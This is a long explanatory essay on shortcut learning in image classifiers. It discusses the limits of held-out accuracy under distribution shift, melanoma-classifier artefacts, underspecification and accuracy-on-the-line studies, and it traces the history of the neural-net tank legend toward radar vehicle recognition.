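# Shortcut learning in image classifiers and the case for explanation over benchmark accuracy

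## What a shortcut is, and the argument it is used to support

An image classifier is a program that takes an image and returns a label from a fixed list, such as "cow", "melanoma" or "truck". Most current classifiers are neural networks, which are long sequences of simple arithmetic operations governed by millions of adjustable numbers. A training procedure sets these numbers by running the network on many labelled images and repeatedly shifting the numbers a little in the direction that would have reduced the error. After training, the network has some rule for getting from pixels to labels, but no engineer chose that rule or wrote it down.

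Shortcut learning occurs when a classifier learns a rule that gives right answers for a reason its designers did not want. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) describes the stock example of networks that classify cows well in ordinary photographs but fail when the cow is not on grassland, because the networks rely on the grass.

Such failures matter in medicine and driving, and some people also cite them to argue that nobody should trust a weapon's targeting system until someone can explain how it reaches its decisions. They reason that if a classifier can score well on a test by relying on grass, a high score cannot show that a targeting system recognises vehicles by the vehicles themselves. The usual illustration is an old story about a tank detector that had learned to recognise the weather instead of tanks. Whether or not the story is true,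 it is not enough to support the argument, which depends on several separate claims about tests, networks and explanations.

### Training, testing and changed conditions

Engineers normally judge a classifier by its held-out accuracy. They split their labelled images at random, train the network on one part, and measure the share of correct answers on the other. The random split makes the two parts alike apart from chance differences; statisticians call such samples independent and identically distributed. *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller and colleagues, 2020) treats the resulting score as a kind of contract about average performance on future images from the same source. If P is the distribution that produced the collection and f is the classifier, held-out accuracy estimates the probability that f(x) = y for an image x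 and its true label y drawn from P. The contract does not cover images from a different distribution P′.

A difference between P and P′ is called a distribution shift. A new camera, a change of season or a hospital with different procedures can each cause one, sometimes without anyone noticing. Benchmark accuracy, the score researchers use to rank classifiers on a shared dataset, is usually held-out accuracy in this sense. Geirhos and colleagues point out that conditions in real use rarely satisfy the assumption behind it.

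### Four nested sets of rules

Geirhos and colleagues define a shortcut by starting from every rule that a network could implement and discarding the rules that fail successive tests. In their toy problem, a network has to sort small pictures that each contain a white star or a white moon. In the training pictures, the stars are always at the top right or bottom left, and the moons are always at the top left or bottom right.

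Many conceivable rules are useless. "Answer star whenever the picture contains a white pixel" is one, since the moons have white pixels too. Other rules fit only the training pictures. A rule that amounts to memorising each picture will fail on new ones, so it can be detected with a held-out test. At least three different rules classify both the training pictures and the held-out pictures correctly. A network could go by shape, by location, or by the number of white pixels, because the moons are smaller than the stars. People looking at the pictures assume that shape is the point, which makes shape the intended rule, but nothing in the training data favours it over the others.

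The network that Geirhos and colleagues trained, a standard one with three layers, went by location. It sorted held-out pictures easily. When the experimenters broke the link between shape and position, its performance fell to random guessing. As sets, the rules nest like this:

intended rule ⊂ rules that pass a held-out test ⊂ rules that fit the training images ⊂ all rules

A shortcut is a rule that works on held-out test images but fails on images that differ systematically from the training images, on which the intended rule still works.

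A network's design affects which shortcuts it can use. A convolutional network, a type common in image recognition, applies the same small filters at every position in the picture, and Geirhos and colleagues note that this would have prevented it from using location. It could still have counted white pixels. Tests, too, can expose some shortcuts and miss others. Randomising the sizes of the stars and moons would expose a network that counts pixels, but one that uses location would still pass if the shapes stayed in their usual corners.

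Steinmann and colleagues, in *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024), define shortcuts similarly, in terms of features. For a given task, a model is intended to use only some features of an image. A correlation between the label and any other feature is spurious, and a model takes a shortcut when it bases its decisions on such a correlation. Their example is a classifier that has to tell waterbirds from landbirds. If every waterbird picture in the collection carries a photographer's signature, that correlation exists only in the collection, and collecting the images more carefully would remove it. But waterbirds spend more time on water, so any representative sample of photographs will contain a correlation between waterbirds and water backgrounds, and the only way to remove it is to seek out pictures of birds in unusual places.

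Shortcuts are related to overfitting, adversarial examples and backdoors. An ordinary held-out test reveals overfitting, the memorising failure already described, but it cannot reveal a shortcut. Adversarial examples are images that someone has altered, often by an amount too small to see, so that a classifier gets them wrong. Geirhos and colleagues regard them as at least partly a consequence of shortcut learning, since the alteration can work on faint patterns that predict the label in the training data. But a shortcut can cause errors without an attacker, for example when the season changes. An attacker can also create a shortcut on purpose by adding images with a small coloured patch and a chosen label to the training set, which security researchers call a backdoor.

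Unfair bias and shortcut learning overlap, but either can occur without the other. Geirhos and colleagues describe an Amazon hiring tool that preferred men because the past decisions in its training data had favored them, and that inferred an applicant's sex from details such as the name of a women's college. If recruiters kept their habits, such a rule could match their decisions for years and would be just as objectionable. Conversely, a classifier that identifies waterbirds by a signature in the corner of the image uses a shortcut but treats nobody unfairly.

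### A surgeon's ink and a ruler

The definition is harder to apply to skin cancer. *Skin Deep Unlearning*, a paper on removing the influence of artefacts from melanoma classifiers, explains that some dermatologists mark a lesion's location on the skin before photographing it, or lay a ruler beside it to show scale. The marks and rulers then appear in the images used to train classifiers.

In *Association Between Surgical Skin Markings in Dermoscopic Images and Diagnostic Performance* (2019), Winkler and colleagues measured how violet surgical ink affected a classifier approved as a medical device for the European market. They photographed 130 moles, 23 melanomas and 107 benign, each with and without ink. Without ink, the classifier caught 22 of the 23 melanomas and cleared 84.1% of the benign moles, leaving 17 false alarms. With ink, it caught all 23 melanomas but cleared only 45.8% of the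 benign moles, and false alarms rose to 58. When they cropped the images to the mole, false alarms fell to 3. That is fewer than the 17 without ink, so something else in the surrounding skin may also have been misleading the classifier. They suggest that ink may have been more common in the training images of melanomas, but they don't claim to have established this as the cause.

This classifier found nearly all the melanomas in images without ink, so it must have learned a good deal about moles and used ink as an additional cue. The nested sets classify each rule as either a shortcut or the intended rule, but the rule a trained network learns can be a mixture of the two.

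Rulers had a less consistent effect. Winkler, Sies and colleagues (2021), in *Association between different scale bars in dermoscopic images and diagnostic performance*, digitally added six scale bars to images of 130 moles, again 23 melanomas and 107 benign. Without a bar, the classifier correctly labelled 87.9% of the benign moles. Four of the six bars cut that share to between 43.9% and zero, where zero means that it labelled every benign mole a melanoma. The other two bars produced no significant drop.

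If doctors continue to mark the moles that worry them, the ink is evidence, possibly very good evidence. A doctor may mark a lesion because of how it feels or because the patient says it has grown, and the photograph shows neither. D'Amour and colleagues discuss this case and argue that the most accurate possible classifier for such data would have to use the mark, because the doctor's judgment may rest on information missing from the image. A network that ignored the mark would score worse on held-out images, and presumably in any clinic where doctors mark moles the same way.

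They still count the ink as a spurious cue, arguing that the classifier would itself be part of the diagnosis, so nobody should expect the marks to be there when it runs. That argument works for clinics where the classifier comes first, but not for those where the doctor marks the skin before photographing it. A better objection for those clinics is that a doctor consults the classifier to get a second opinion. If her mark raises the score, she gets her own suspicion back as a number and may take it for confirmation. Some doctors also use ink only to show where the mole is, and a benign mole marked for that reason is likely to cause a false alarm.

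The ruler is harder to defend. Doctors may tend to measure the moles that worry them, so the presence of a ruler could carry some information. But the effect depended heavily on which manufacturer's scale bar the experimenters had added, and the make of a ruler has no bearing on whether a mole is malignant.

Researchers do not agree on a criterion for settling such cases. *The pragmatic frames of spurious correlations in machine learning* (Bell and Wang, 2024) surveyed 287 papers to find out why researchers call correlations spurious. In statistics, "spurious" means non-causal, but only 12 of the papers (4%) used a causal definition. The most common reason, given in 126 papers, was that the correlation would not generalise to new data. Other reasons were that it was irrelevant to the task (104 papers), harmful (80), or unlike anything a human would use (53). Some papers gave more than one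 reason.

These criteria give conflicting answers about the ink. Ink has nothing to do with the biology of the mole, so it fails on relevance. Whether it generalises depends on which clinics are considered. A human dermatologist might well use a colleague's ink mark in a photograph as a clue. The ink leads to harm, through needless worry and surgery, only where doctors mark benign moles. The causal definition doesn't distinguish the ink from features the classifier is supposed to use. Drawing on a mole does not make it cancerous, but neither would painting an irregular border on it, because the look of a melanoma is an effect of the disease.

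It seems best to call a rule a shortcut only relative to a stated task and a stated range of conditions. Bell and Wang observe that no rule can hold up under every possible shift, so anyone who demanded unlimited generality would have to call every correlation spurious. Relying on ink is a shortcut if the task is to judge the mole in clinics whose marking habits differ. But ink is a legitimate cue if the task is to estimate a patient's risk from everything in the photograph at one hospital, as long as its marking habits stay the same. Even a perfect explanation of how the network uses ink would not settle which description applies, because someone would still have to decide whether the network should be allowed to use it.

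### Four kinds of evidence about a classifier

Held-out accuracy is the easiest evidence to obtain about a classifier, but it measures only average performance on data similar to the training data. A stress test uses data that someone has made or chosen to differ from the training data in a known way. D'Amour and colleagues describe three forms. An evaluator can break the results down by subgroup, such as skin type. She can measure average accuracy on a deliberately different collection, such as images with added noise or images from another instrument. She can also alter individual images in a way that should not matter and check whether the answer changes. The ink experiment took this third form, since each mole served as its own comparison. Researchers still use this classification, for example in *On Aligning Prediction Models with Clinical Experiential Learning* (2025), a study of prediction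 models for prostate cancer.

A post hoc explanation is an account of a trained network's decisions that a separate method produces afterwards. The most familiar kind is the heatmap, which marks the parts of an image that influenced a prediction. Delzer and Bender (2026), in *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*, also describe counterfactual methods, which change an image just enough to flip the decision so that a person can compare the two versions. In the ink study, Winkler and colleagues made heatmaps that linked the blue markings to the false alarms, but these supported a suspicion the experimenters already had, since they had applied the ink themselves to test for it.

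A mechanistic explanation identifies which internal features the network computes and how they combine into the output. For the stars and moons, it might identify the units that respond to brightness in the top right corner and show how the answer "star" depends on them. That would reveal the location rule without testing the network on rearranged pictures.

Held-out tests and stress tests show what a classifier does with particular images. An explanation, such as a heatmap or a diagram of internal features, adds a claim about why the classifier does this, and therefore about what it would do with images nobody has tried. This makes explanations attractive, but it also adds a way to go wrong, because an explanation can look reasonable and still misdescribe the network.

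### The argument and its two conclusions

The case for demanding explanation rests on four premises:

1. Held-out accuracy cannot separate a shortcut from the intended rule.
2. Real classifiers rely on shortcuts and fail when conditions shift.
3. Nobody can count on a test to reveal a shortcut that its designers have not thought of.
4. Explanation can reveal such a shortcut.

People draw two conclusions from these premises. The weak one is that held-out accuracy is not enough to justify trust in a classifier, and the strong one is that only explanation can justify that trust. People often shift from one to the other.

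The weak conclusion needs only the first two premises. One is that held-out accuracy cannot separate the two kinds of rule, which follows almost directly from the definition of a shortcut, since both kinds pass the held-out test. The other is that real classifiers take shortcuts, which is an empirical claim. The argument needs this premise because if networks hardly ever took shortcuts, the mere possibility would give a buyer little reason to distrust a good score.

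One can accept all of that and still reject the strong conclusion. Geirhos and colleagues, who did much to make shortcut learning a recognised problem, rely mainly on better tests to detect it. They want researchers to routinely test models on systematically different data, using tests with a clear distribution shift, a well-defined intended solution and enough difficulty that most current models struggle. Delzer and Bender put more weight on explanation. They argue that accuracy alone is insufficient in safety-critical work, and that audits based on explanation methods have repeatedly uncovered failures in classifiers that had scored well. They also had reason for caution, because in their own experiments an automated method for grouping heatmaps struggled when the features were complex.

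A test can reveal a shortcut that nobody suspected, so the premise about tests is false if read strictly. Suppose an experimenter who has never thought about location asks schoolchildren for new drawings of stars and moons. The children put the shapes wherever they like, the network does badly, and she learns that something is wrong before she knows what. But she learns this only because the new drawings happen to break the correlation between shape and location. If the children had copied the layout of the originals, the network would have passed and she would not have discovered the problem. The premise is therefore right that nobody can count on such a discovery, although collecting data from many independent sources makes it more likely.

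The premise about explanation is weaker than it first appears, because a method that can reveal an unsuspected shortcut may still miss most of them. Such a method would be like a stress test, useful but not dependable. The strong conclusion requires showing that explanation finds unsuspected shortcuts dependably, that it does so where varied testing fails, and that the people who read the explanations recognise a shortcut when they see one. Someone who doubts this can still value explanations as a source of suspicions that an evaluator then tests.

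An authority approving target-recognition systems for weapons would have to run harder and more varied trials if it accepted only the weak conclusion. If it accepted the strong conclusion, it would have to refuse any classifier whose workings nobody can yet explain, however well it did in those trials.

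## Why held-out accuracy cannot tell a shortcut from the intended rule

A held-out test comes with a mathematical guarantee. Suppose a classifier would label a fraction a of all images from some source correctly, and an engineer measures its accuracy â on n test images from that source. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result in probability theory, limits the chance that the two differ by t or more:

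P(|â − a| ≥ t) ≤ 2e^(−2nt²)

Setting the right-hand side to 5% and solving for t gives t = √(ln 40 / (2n)). With 10,000 images this comes to 0.0136, so the measured accuracy lies within about 1.4 percentage points of the true accuracy at 95% confidence. Four times as many images would halve the margin.

The inequality holds for any classifier and any source, provided the engineer did not use the test images to choose the classifier and drew them independently from the source she cares about. If she tries 1,000 classifiers on the same 10,000 images and keeps the best, the guarantee has to cover all of them at once, and the margin grows to about 2.3 points. The second condition is a problem when the source changes, because a larger test set narrows the margin around accuracy on the old source but guarantees nothing about accuracy on a new one. The calculation also uses only the number of right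 answers, so two classifiers with the same number get the same guarantee, whatever rules they follow.

### An invented example with tanks and sky

Suppose an army photographs the same countryside with and without its tanks, and half the images contain a tank. The sky is clear in 98% of the tank images and cloudy in 98% of the others, so the rule "clear sky means tank" is 98% accurate. The intended rule is to look for the tank. Suppose this rule misses 10% of the tanks because trees hide them, but produces no false positives. It is right on 90% of the tank images and all of the others, so its accuracy is 95%.

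A three-point gap on 10,000 held-out images is too large to attribute to chance. An engineer who chooses by score will pick the sky rule, and a larger test set would only make her more confident in that choice.

A network could also combine the two cues, answering "tank" if it detects a tank or the sky is clear. That rule gets 99.8% of the tank images right, because nearly all the hidden tanks are under a clear sky, and 98% of the images without tanks, for an average of 98.9%. No rule based on these two cues can do better on this collection. Training reduces error on images like these, so it pushes a network towards the combined rule.

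Now suppose the army uses the three rules in two other places. In the first, the sky is clear half the time, whether or not tanks are present. In the second, the original link between sky and tanks is reversed, perhaps because the enemy moves its tanks under cloud.

| Rule | Original collection | Sky unrelated to tanks | Link reversed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Go by the sky | 98% | 50% | 2% |
| Look for the tank | 95% | 95% | 95% |
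| Look for the tank, then go by the sky | 98.9% | 72.5% | 46.1% |

The intended rule remains 95% accurate as long as trees hide tanks equally often everywhere. It scores lowest on the held-out test but highest in both of the other places.

A similar reversal occurs with trained text classifiers. *Disentangling Spurious Correlations* (2026) compares ordinary training with invariant risk minimisation, a method that uses data from several environments and penalises reliance on cues whose link to the label varies between them. The experiments cover three kinds of misleading correlation in each of three datasets. Ordinary training had higher held-out accuracy in all nine cases, by 2.2 to 11.7 points, but lower accuracy in all nine, by 6.9 to 58.1 points, when the experimenters inverted the shortcut. Inverting the shortcut is close to the harshest possible shift, so these results show that the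 ranking can flip but give little evidence of how often it does.

### Sorting the test images

The 10,000 test images in the tank example contain evidence against the sky rule. About 4,900 show a tank under a clear sky and 4,900 show no tank under cloud. The other 200 are split evenly between tanks under cloud and empty scenes in sunshine. The sky rule gets all 200 wrong, while the intended rule gets about 190 right. An engineer who sorted the images by sky and scored each group separately would discover the shortcut at once. Overall accuracy hides the shortcut because these 200 images are only 2% of the total.

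But she would have to think of the sky first, and the images would have to include exceptions. If every image with a tank had a clear sky and every image without one had a cloudy sky, the sky rule would score 100%, and no analysis of its answers on those images could distinguish it from a perfect tank detector. She would need new photographs or a way to examine the network itself.

The number of images she needs depends on how rare the exceptions are. If a fraction p of images break the pattern, the chance that n independent images include none of them is (1 − p)ⁿ, or roughly e^(−pn) for small p. This falls to 5% when pn equals ln 20, or about 3, so she needs about 3/p images for a 95% chance of seeing at least one exception. For p = 2% that is 150 images, but for one in 10,000 it is 30,000, three times the size of her test set. A single exception would not help her much, because every classifier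 makes some mistakes and an error on that image would look like any other. To estimate accuracy on the exceptions to within about 14 points, she would need 100 of them, and collecting those at random would take about a million images.

A very high score can at least rule out some shortcuts. A classifier that scores 99.5% on the original collection cannot be relying on the sky alone, since the sky matches the label only 98% of the time. But this reasoning works only for a cue that someone has already identified and only if they have counted how often it matches the label.

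### Equal scores, different networks

In the tank example, the collection favours the wrong rule, so two networks trained on it in the same way should go wrong in the same way. D'Amour and colleagues call this a structural failure. Their main concern, however, is underspecification, which can arise even when the intended rule scores as well as any other. They call a training procedure underspecified if it could return many different classifiers with about the same held-out accuracy. Which one it returns depends on arbitrary details such as the random seed, a number that fixes the network's starting values and other chance elements of training.

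They illustrate this with a textbook model of an epidemic, in which β is the rate at which infected people pass on the disease and D is the average number of days they remain infectious. Early on, when nearly everyone is still susceptible, infections grow exponentially at the rate β − 1/D. Case counts from those weeks determine this rate, but not β or D individually. For example, β = 0.5 with D = 4 and β = 0.35 with D = 10 both give a growth rate of 0.25 per day. In their simulation, pairs of values that fit the early data equally well gave forecasts of the peak that differed by orders of magnitude.

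They looked for the same thing in image classifiers by training 50 copies of ResNet-50, a standard convolutional network, on the large photograph collection ImageNet. The copies differed only in their random seed. Their held-out accuracy averaged 75.9%, with a standard deviation of about 0.1 points, so they would look the same on a benchmark. On heavily pixelated versions of the test images, the average was 19.7% and the standard deviation was 2.4 points, more than twenty times as large. A copy's held-out score did not reliably predict its rank on the pixelated images.

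Most of the drop in accuracy did not depend on the seed. Pixelation lowered accuracy by an average of 56 points, and changing the seed shifted the result by only a few points. On ObjectNet, a collection of pictures of familiar objects in unusual settings, the copies averaged 25.9% with a standard deviation of 0.2 points, so any seed would have produced a poor classifier for those pictures. The copies still differed in which pictures they got wrong. Two copies typically gave different answers on 51% of the ObjectNet images, compared with 25% of the ImageNet images from the same categories, although classifiers that are usually wrong also have more chances to disagree.

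Greater scale raised average accuracy but did not remove the variation between copies. D'Amour and colleagues also made 30 copies of a much larger network, pretrained on some 300 million images. Their accuracy on the pixelated images averaged 55.5%. When the contrast was changed, the standard deviation of accuracy across the copies was 1.9 points, compared with 0.1 on the ordinary test.

D'Amour and colleagues trained ten copies of a classifier for diabetic retinopathy, an eye disease, that differed only in the random starting values for the last stage of training. The copies' performance varied more on images from a type of camera absent from the training data than on the standard held-out test set, and the smaller number of such images (287 against 3,712) did not easily explain the difference. The researchers also compared two copies' calibration, or how closely their predicted probabilities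 matched the actual frequency of disease. It was nearly identical on the four familiar camera types but clearly different on the fifth. A clinic that owned the fifth type of camera could not have used the held-out test set to choose between the two copies.

Training many copies and keeping the one that does best on a harder test may not be a reliable solution. *On the Extreme Variance of Certified Local Robustness Across Model Seeds* (2026) examines certified robustness, which requires a proof that no alteration below a given size can change the classifier's answer on an image. For classifiers of handwritten digits, seeds that did well on one test set also did well on a second. But for a dataset called Mars Frost, the correlation between the two test sets was as low as 31.1%, so a seed that did well on one might well have done so by chance. Variation between seeds also complicates comparisons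 between designs. *Accounting for Underspecification in Statistical Claims of Model Superiority* (2025) uses simulations to show that, once researchers in medical imaging allow for this variation, they need stronger evidence before they can call one model better than another.

### Accuracy on the line

All this might suggest that held-out accuracy says little about how a classifier will do in new conditions. Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021), in *Accuracy on the Line*, found that it often says a great deal. They trained more than 3,000 models of many kinds, from nearest-neighbour methods to modern neural networks, and measured each one's accuracy on held-out data and again on data from a shifted source. They then plotted one accuracy against the other, after stretching both axes with the probit function Φ⁻¹, which converts a percentage into the matching number of standard deviations on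 a bell curve. For many shifts the points fell close to a straight line:

Φ⁻¹(accuracy under shift) ≈ m · Φ⁻¹(held-out accuracy) + b

The fit was tight in most cases. R², the share of the variation that the line accounts for, was 0.996 for 219 ImageNet classifiers on ImageNet-V2, a newer test set whose makers closely followed the original collection method. It was 0.984 for 162 satellite-image classifiers trained on images from 2002 to 2013 and tested on images from 2016 to 2018. On wildlife photographs from new camera locations, it was 0.88 for pretrained networks but only 0.54 for networks trained from scratch.

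This is a serious objection to the first premise. The shift in the invented example reverses the ranking of the rules, but in most of these real cases the ranking stayed the same. An army that expected these milder shifts could reasonably choose the classifier with the best held-out score.

The best classifier may still not be good enough, because accuracy usually fell under the shift, even where the line was perfect. With a slope of 0.7 and an intercept of 0, a held-out accuracy of 95% corresponds to 87.5% under the shift, and 98% corresponds to about 92.5%. *Data Curation Matters* (2025), a study of tabular data, points out that such predictions require knowing the slope and intercept. Estimating them means first testing several classifiers in the new conditions. A straight line also does not rule out shortcuts, since classifiers that all relied on the same background to a similar degree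 would lose accuracy together when it changed.

Miller and colleagues offer a simplified theory of when to expect a line. They treat each class of images as a cloud of points in d dimensions, and assume that the shift resizes the clouds and moves their centres, partly in a random direction. A linear classifier relies on one direction, and when d is large, a random direction is almost perpendicular to it. The random part of the movement therefore has little effect on any classifier, and the rest of the shift affects them all by the same formula. Departures from the line shrink in proportion to 1/√d.

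The theorem assumes that the direction of the shift does not depend on the classifiers. A change in the link between weather and tanks violates this assumption because it moves the images along the direction that the sky rule uses. An adversary who knows the classifiers and chooses the shift to defeat them also violates it, and Miller and colleagues note that accuracy can then be far from the line.

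### When the line breaks

Miller and colleagues found exceptions in real data as well. The clearest was Camelyon17, a collection of breast tissue images used to test whether models can detect tumours at a hospital absent from the training data. Among models with 95% held-out accuracy, accuracy at the new hospital ranged from about 50%, no better than guessing, to 95%. Averaging each model's results over ten training runs did not remove the spread.

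Using the same images, Teney, Oh and colleagues (2022) found cases where classifiers with higher held-out accuracy did worse at the new hospital (*ID and OOD Performance Are Sometimes Inversely Correlated on Real-world Datasets*). They made 1,000 classifiers by taking ten pretrained copies of one network and retraining the last layer of each with ten seeds, for one to ten passes through the data. Among classifiers built from the same copy, higher held-out accuracy went with lower accuracy at the new hospital for nearly every copy, although the held-out scores covered a narrow range. They then added a method that pushes classifiers trained side by side to rely on different features. This widened the range and clearly showed that accuracy at the new hospital rose with held-out accuracy up to a point and then fell.

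Wenzel and colleagues had reported seeing no such trade-off in a large study. Teney and colleagues could hide the trade-off in their own data by keeping only the classifiers trained for ten passes and plotting all ten copies together. The remaining points formed a vertical line, with similar held-out scores but very different scores at the new hospital. They also criticise the common practice of discarding any classifier whose held-out score falls short of the best, because this removes the classifiers that would reveal a trade-off.

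Their explanation resembles the arithmetic of the tanks. They prove that, in a simple linear model, adding a spurious feature lowers error on the original source and raises it on a source where the feature's link to the target has changed enough. Mild shifts should therefore produce the rising line, and larger ones should produce scatter or a falling line. They saw falling patterns of varying strength in four of five further datasets, including one of waterbirds and landbirds. They concede that it is hard to estimate how common such cases are.

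Sanyal, Hu and colleagues (2024) showed in *Accuracy on the wrong line* that noisy data combined with irrelevant features can also make the correlation between held-out accuracy and accuracy under shift negative, so a negative correlation does not by itself prove that a classifier has learned a shortcut. The type of classifier matters too. *Generative Classifiers Avoid Shortcut Solutions* (2025) examines classifiers that model what each class looks like and choose the class that best accounts for the image. On two benchmarks, these classifiers did better under shift than conventional ones with the same held-out accuracy, by a wide margin on one and a small margin on the other.

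Two papers from 2025 give reason to doubt that the benchmarks behind the line could have exposed shortcuts. In *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?*, Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues (2025) worked out the conditions under which a shift reveals that a model relies on spurious features, and showed that the line disappears when those conditions hold. Most of the leading datasets they audited still showed the line. Stanford HAI's *Better Benchmarks for Safety-Critical AI Applications* (2025) gives the example of X-rays of collapsed lungs, many of which show the chest tube that doctors insert after the diagnosis. If tubes are just as common among the sick patients in the new test set, a classifier that looks for tubes will also score well on that set.

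This explains the linear trend between held-out accuracy and accuracy under distribution shift, but the trend is still useful. If the shifts a buyer expects leave the shortcuts intact, the ranking of models by held-out accuracy should still hold. But a linear trend on standard benchmarks is poor evidence that shortcuts are harmless, because most of those benchmarks could not have shown the harm.

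In *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*, Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025) built a procedure that searches a shifted test set for images on which classifiers with higher held-out accuracy do worse. They trained 1,800 classifiers on four collections of chest X-rays and tested them on a fifth. Held-out accuracy had a correlation of 0.86 with accuracy on the whole fifth collection, but −0.60 with accuracy on 55,000 of its 71,433 images. The overall correlation was still positive because the classifiers with higher held-out accuracy gained enough on the other 16,433 images to outweigh what they lost on the 55,000.

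Because such a search is likely to turn up something by luck, they used one group of classifiers to find the images and another to measure the correlation. The result held even when the two groups had different architectures. The correlation stayed positive on random subsets and was close to zero on the images that classifiers most often got wrong. The size of the problem varied greatly between datasets. In a collection of photographs, paintings, cartoons and sketches, the largest subset with a clearly negative correlation contained only 250 of 3,929 images.

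The evidence that shortcuts cause the pattern is less direct. The 55,000 X-rays differ from the full set in some recorded ways. For example, one category of chest conditions appears in 68% of them and 61% of the full set. But a difference that small hardly explains why the correlation changes sign, and Salaudeen and colleagues accept that people may be unable to perceive or describe the features responsible.

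Held-out accuracy is therefore useful for ranking classifiers when the shift is mild, or when tests of similar classifiers have already shown a linear relationship between held-out accuracy and accuracy under the shift. But neither a good score nor this relationship shows that a classifier uses the intended rule. A buyer also cannot assume that the relationship will hold in untested conditions because, as Teney and colleagues point out, one cannot know in advance how the two accuracies will be related on a given task.

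Held-out accuracy is harder to interpret for large pretrained models, because an outside evaluator without access to the training data may be unable to tell which images were held out. Salaudeen and colleagues tested vision-language models, which learn from images paired with text, without training them further on each task. The correlations on the selected images were positive, from 0.62 to 1.00, but they warn against reading this as robustness, because the models may have been trained on both sets of images or on neither. *In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization* (Mayilvahanan, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2025) raises the same difficulty about training data gathered from the web, which covers so many kinds of image that a test meant to be unfamiliar may contain kinds the model has already seen.

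## The tank story and real results on radar images of vehicles

The best-known version of the tank story comes from the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus and his brother Stuart, an engineer, who published it in 1992 in "What Artificial Experts Can and Cannot Do". They set it in the early days of the perceptron, a simple kind of neural network dating from the late 1950s. The army wanted a network to recognise tanks partly hidden behind trees, so researchers photographed a wood without tanks and then the same wood with tanks. The trained network could sort these pictures, as well as others that the researchers had kept out of training. But when they took more photographs in the same wood, the network failed completely. Someone eventually noticed that the original pictures without tanks came from a cloudy day and the ones with tanks from a sunny day, so the network had learned to tell woods with shadows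 from woods without them.

The Dreyfuses gave no source and called the story a "legend". Hubert Dreyfus used nearly the same passage in a book that year but left out the word "legend", so the story reads as fact, as the blogger jefftk (2015) points out in *Detecting Tanks*. The story also made jefftk suspicious because it lets readers feel superior to the experts of the day and because nobody who worked on such a project has come forward to confirm it.

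In *The Neural Net Tank Urban Legend*, the essayist Gwern collected versions from the following 25 years, and they contradict one another on almost every detail. In the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky's 2008 version, the tanks are under cloud and the empty forest is in sunshine, the reverse of the Dreyfus version. A 2002 lecture at Rice University sets the story in the 1991 Gulf War. The US military wants unmanned tanks to tell friend from enemy, but the network relies on photo quality because the pictures of enemy tanks are blurred spy photographs. In the literary scholar N. Katherine Hayles's version, the network separates real tanks from plywood ones. Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of AI research, blamed a difference in how two rolls of film were developed. One person remembers hearing the story in 1984 with pigeons instead of a network.

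The versions also differ on how people discovered the failure. In Minsky's version, the researchers notice within hours. In Yudkowsky's, the Pentagon runs its own tests and sends the network back, and in another the network fails at a demonstration for the military. In some versions, it fails on the first pictures from outside the training set, which Gwern notes would be ordinary overfitting rather than a shortcut.

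How people discover and explain the failure matters more to the argument about explanation than the weather does. In most versions, the network fails on new photographs, and someone then finds the cause by looking through the old ones, without examining the network. Some tellers, such as Neil Fraser in 1998, still present the story as a lesson about how hard networks are to understand. But if it had happened as the Dreyfuses describe, a test would have revealed a shortcut that the test's designers had not thought of, and the discovery would have depended partly on luck with the weather.

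Gwern also quotes a true story that ends differently. Thomas Dietterich, a machine learning researcher, wanted pictures of 54 classes of insects in alcohol and hired students, who photographed one class at a time. The classifier did surprisingly well, but a heatmap showed that it was ignoring the insects and using the bubbles in the alcohol, which differed from day to day.

### Where the story may have come from

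Gwern traces the tank story to a real project. In 1962 and 1963, Laveen Kanal and N. C. Randall worked at Philco-Ford on a system to recognise tanks in aerial photographs, and published a paper on it in 1964. Their network had layers of threshold units, each of which switches on if the sum of its weighted inputs is high enough. They set the weights by statistical estimation instead of repeated correction. Kanal recalled in 1991 that the method worked well enough for the Army agency behind the project to classify the final reports. The funding they had been promised then went to a group working on an optical method.

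This system probably could not have learned overall brightness. A 1962 report from the same project describes preparing the photographs with a Laplacian, an operation that compares each pixel with its neighbours. In its simplest form, it replaces the brightness I(x, y) of a pixel with

I(x+1, y) + I(x−1, y) + I(x, y+1) + I(x, y−1) − 4I(x, y)

If every pixel becomes brighter by the same amount c, the first four terms add 4c and the last subtracts 4c, so the result does not change. The 1962 report lists the removal of absolute brightness among the operation's effects. But shadows have edges, which the Laplacian preserves, so this step would not have prevented the failure the Dreyfuses describe. Gwern adds that Kanal and Randall's photographs appear to have been taken from low altitude in similar lighting, which also makes a difference in shadows less likely.

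The other piece of evidence is an email that the computer scientist Edward Fredkin sent to Yudkowsky in 2013, saying that the story came from him. About fifty years earlier, Fredkin had attended a meeting in Los Angeles where a speaker described a network that could detect tanks in a picture. Fredkin replied that the picture with tanks was obviously from a sunny day and the one without them from a cloudy day. He suggested that the network had only learned to tell a bright picture from a dim one, but he does not say that anyone checked this.

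Gwern proposes that the talk was about Kanal and Randall's system and that people repeated Fredkin's objection until they were reporting it as a finding. Nobody published a correction because the Army had classified the later reports, and the Dreyfuses eventually gave the story its standard form. This is plausible, but the link is circumstantial, since Fredkin does not name the speaker and was remembering an event from half a century earlier. Secrecy could also have hidden a real failure, though Gwern argues that other reports or spin-off projects would probably have surfaced by now. Nobody has produced evidence that the failure took place.

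Gwern concludes that misleading datasets are a real danger but that the tank story exaggerates it. Engineers now usually standardise the brightness of their images and train on randomly brightened, cropped and flipped copies. Convolutional networks are built to pick up edges and local patterns rather than averages over the whole picture. Most are also first trained on a large, varied collection of photographs, where no single shortcut works for many categories at once. Gwern cites a 2011 study by Antonio Torralba and Alexei Efros in which an older kind of classifier was trained to find cars in one collection, and its score fell from 57% to 36% on another, a large loss but far from total failure. Gwern argues that if the problem were serious and common, people could cite real systems it had made useless instead of a story from the 1960s.

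Most of these precautions protect against a difference in overall brightness. They protect less against the texture of the ground around a vehicle, which consists of the edges and local patterns that convolutional networks pick up. Researchers have tested this on radar images for more than twenty years.

### Ten military vehicles on grass

Synthetic aperture radar (SAR) sends radio pulses from a moving aircraft or satellite and combines the echoes into an image. It works at night and through cloud, which makes it useful to armed forces. Bright pixels mark spots on the ground that return a strong echo. A vehicle shows up as a cluster of bright points, with a dark shadow behind it where it blocks the beam. The rest of the image is clutter, the echo from the ground and vegetation around the vehicle.

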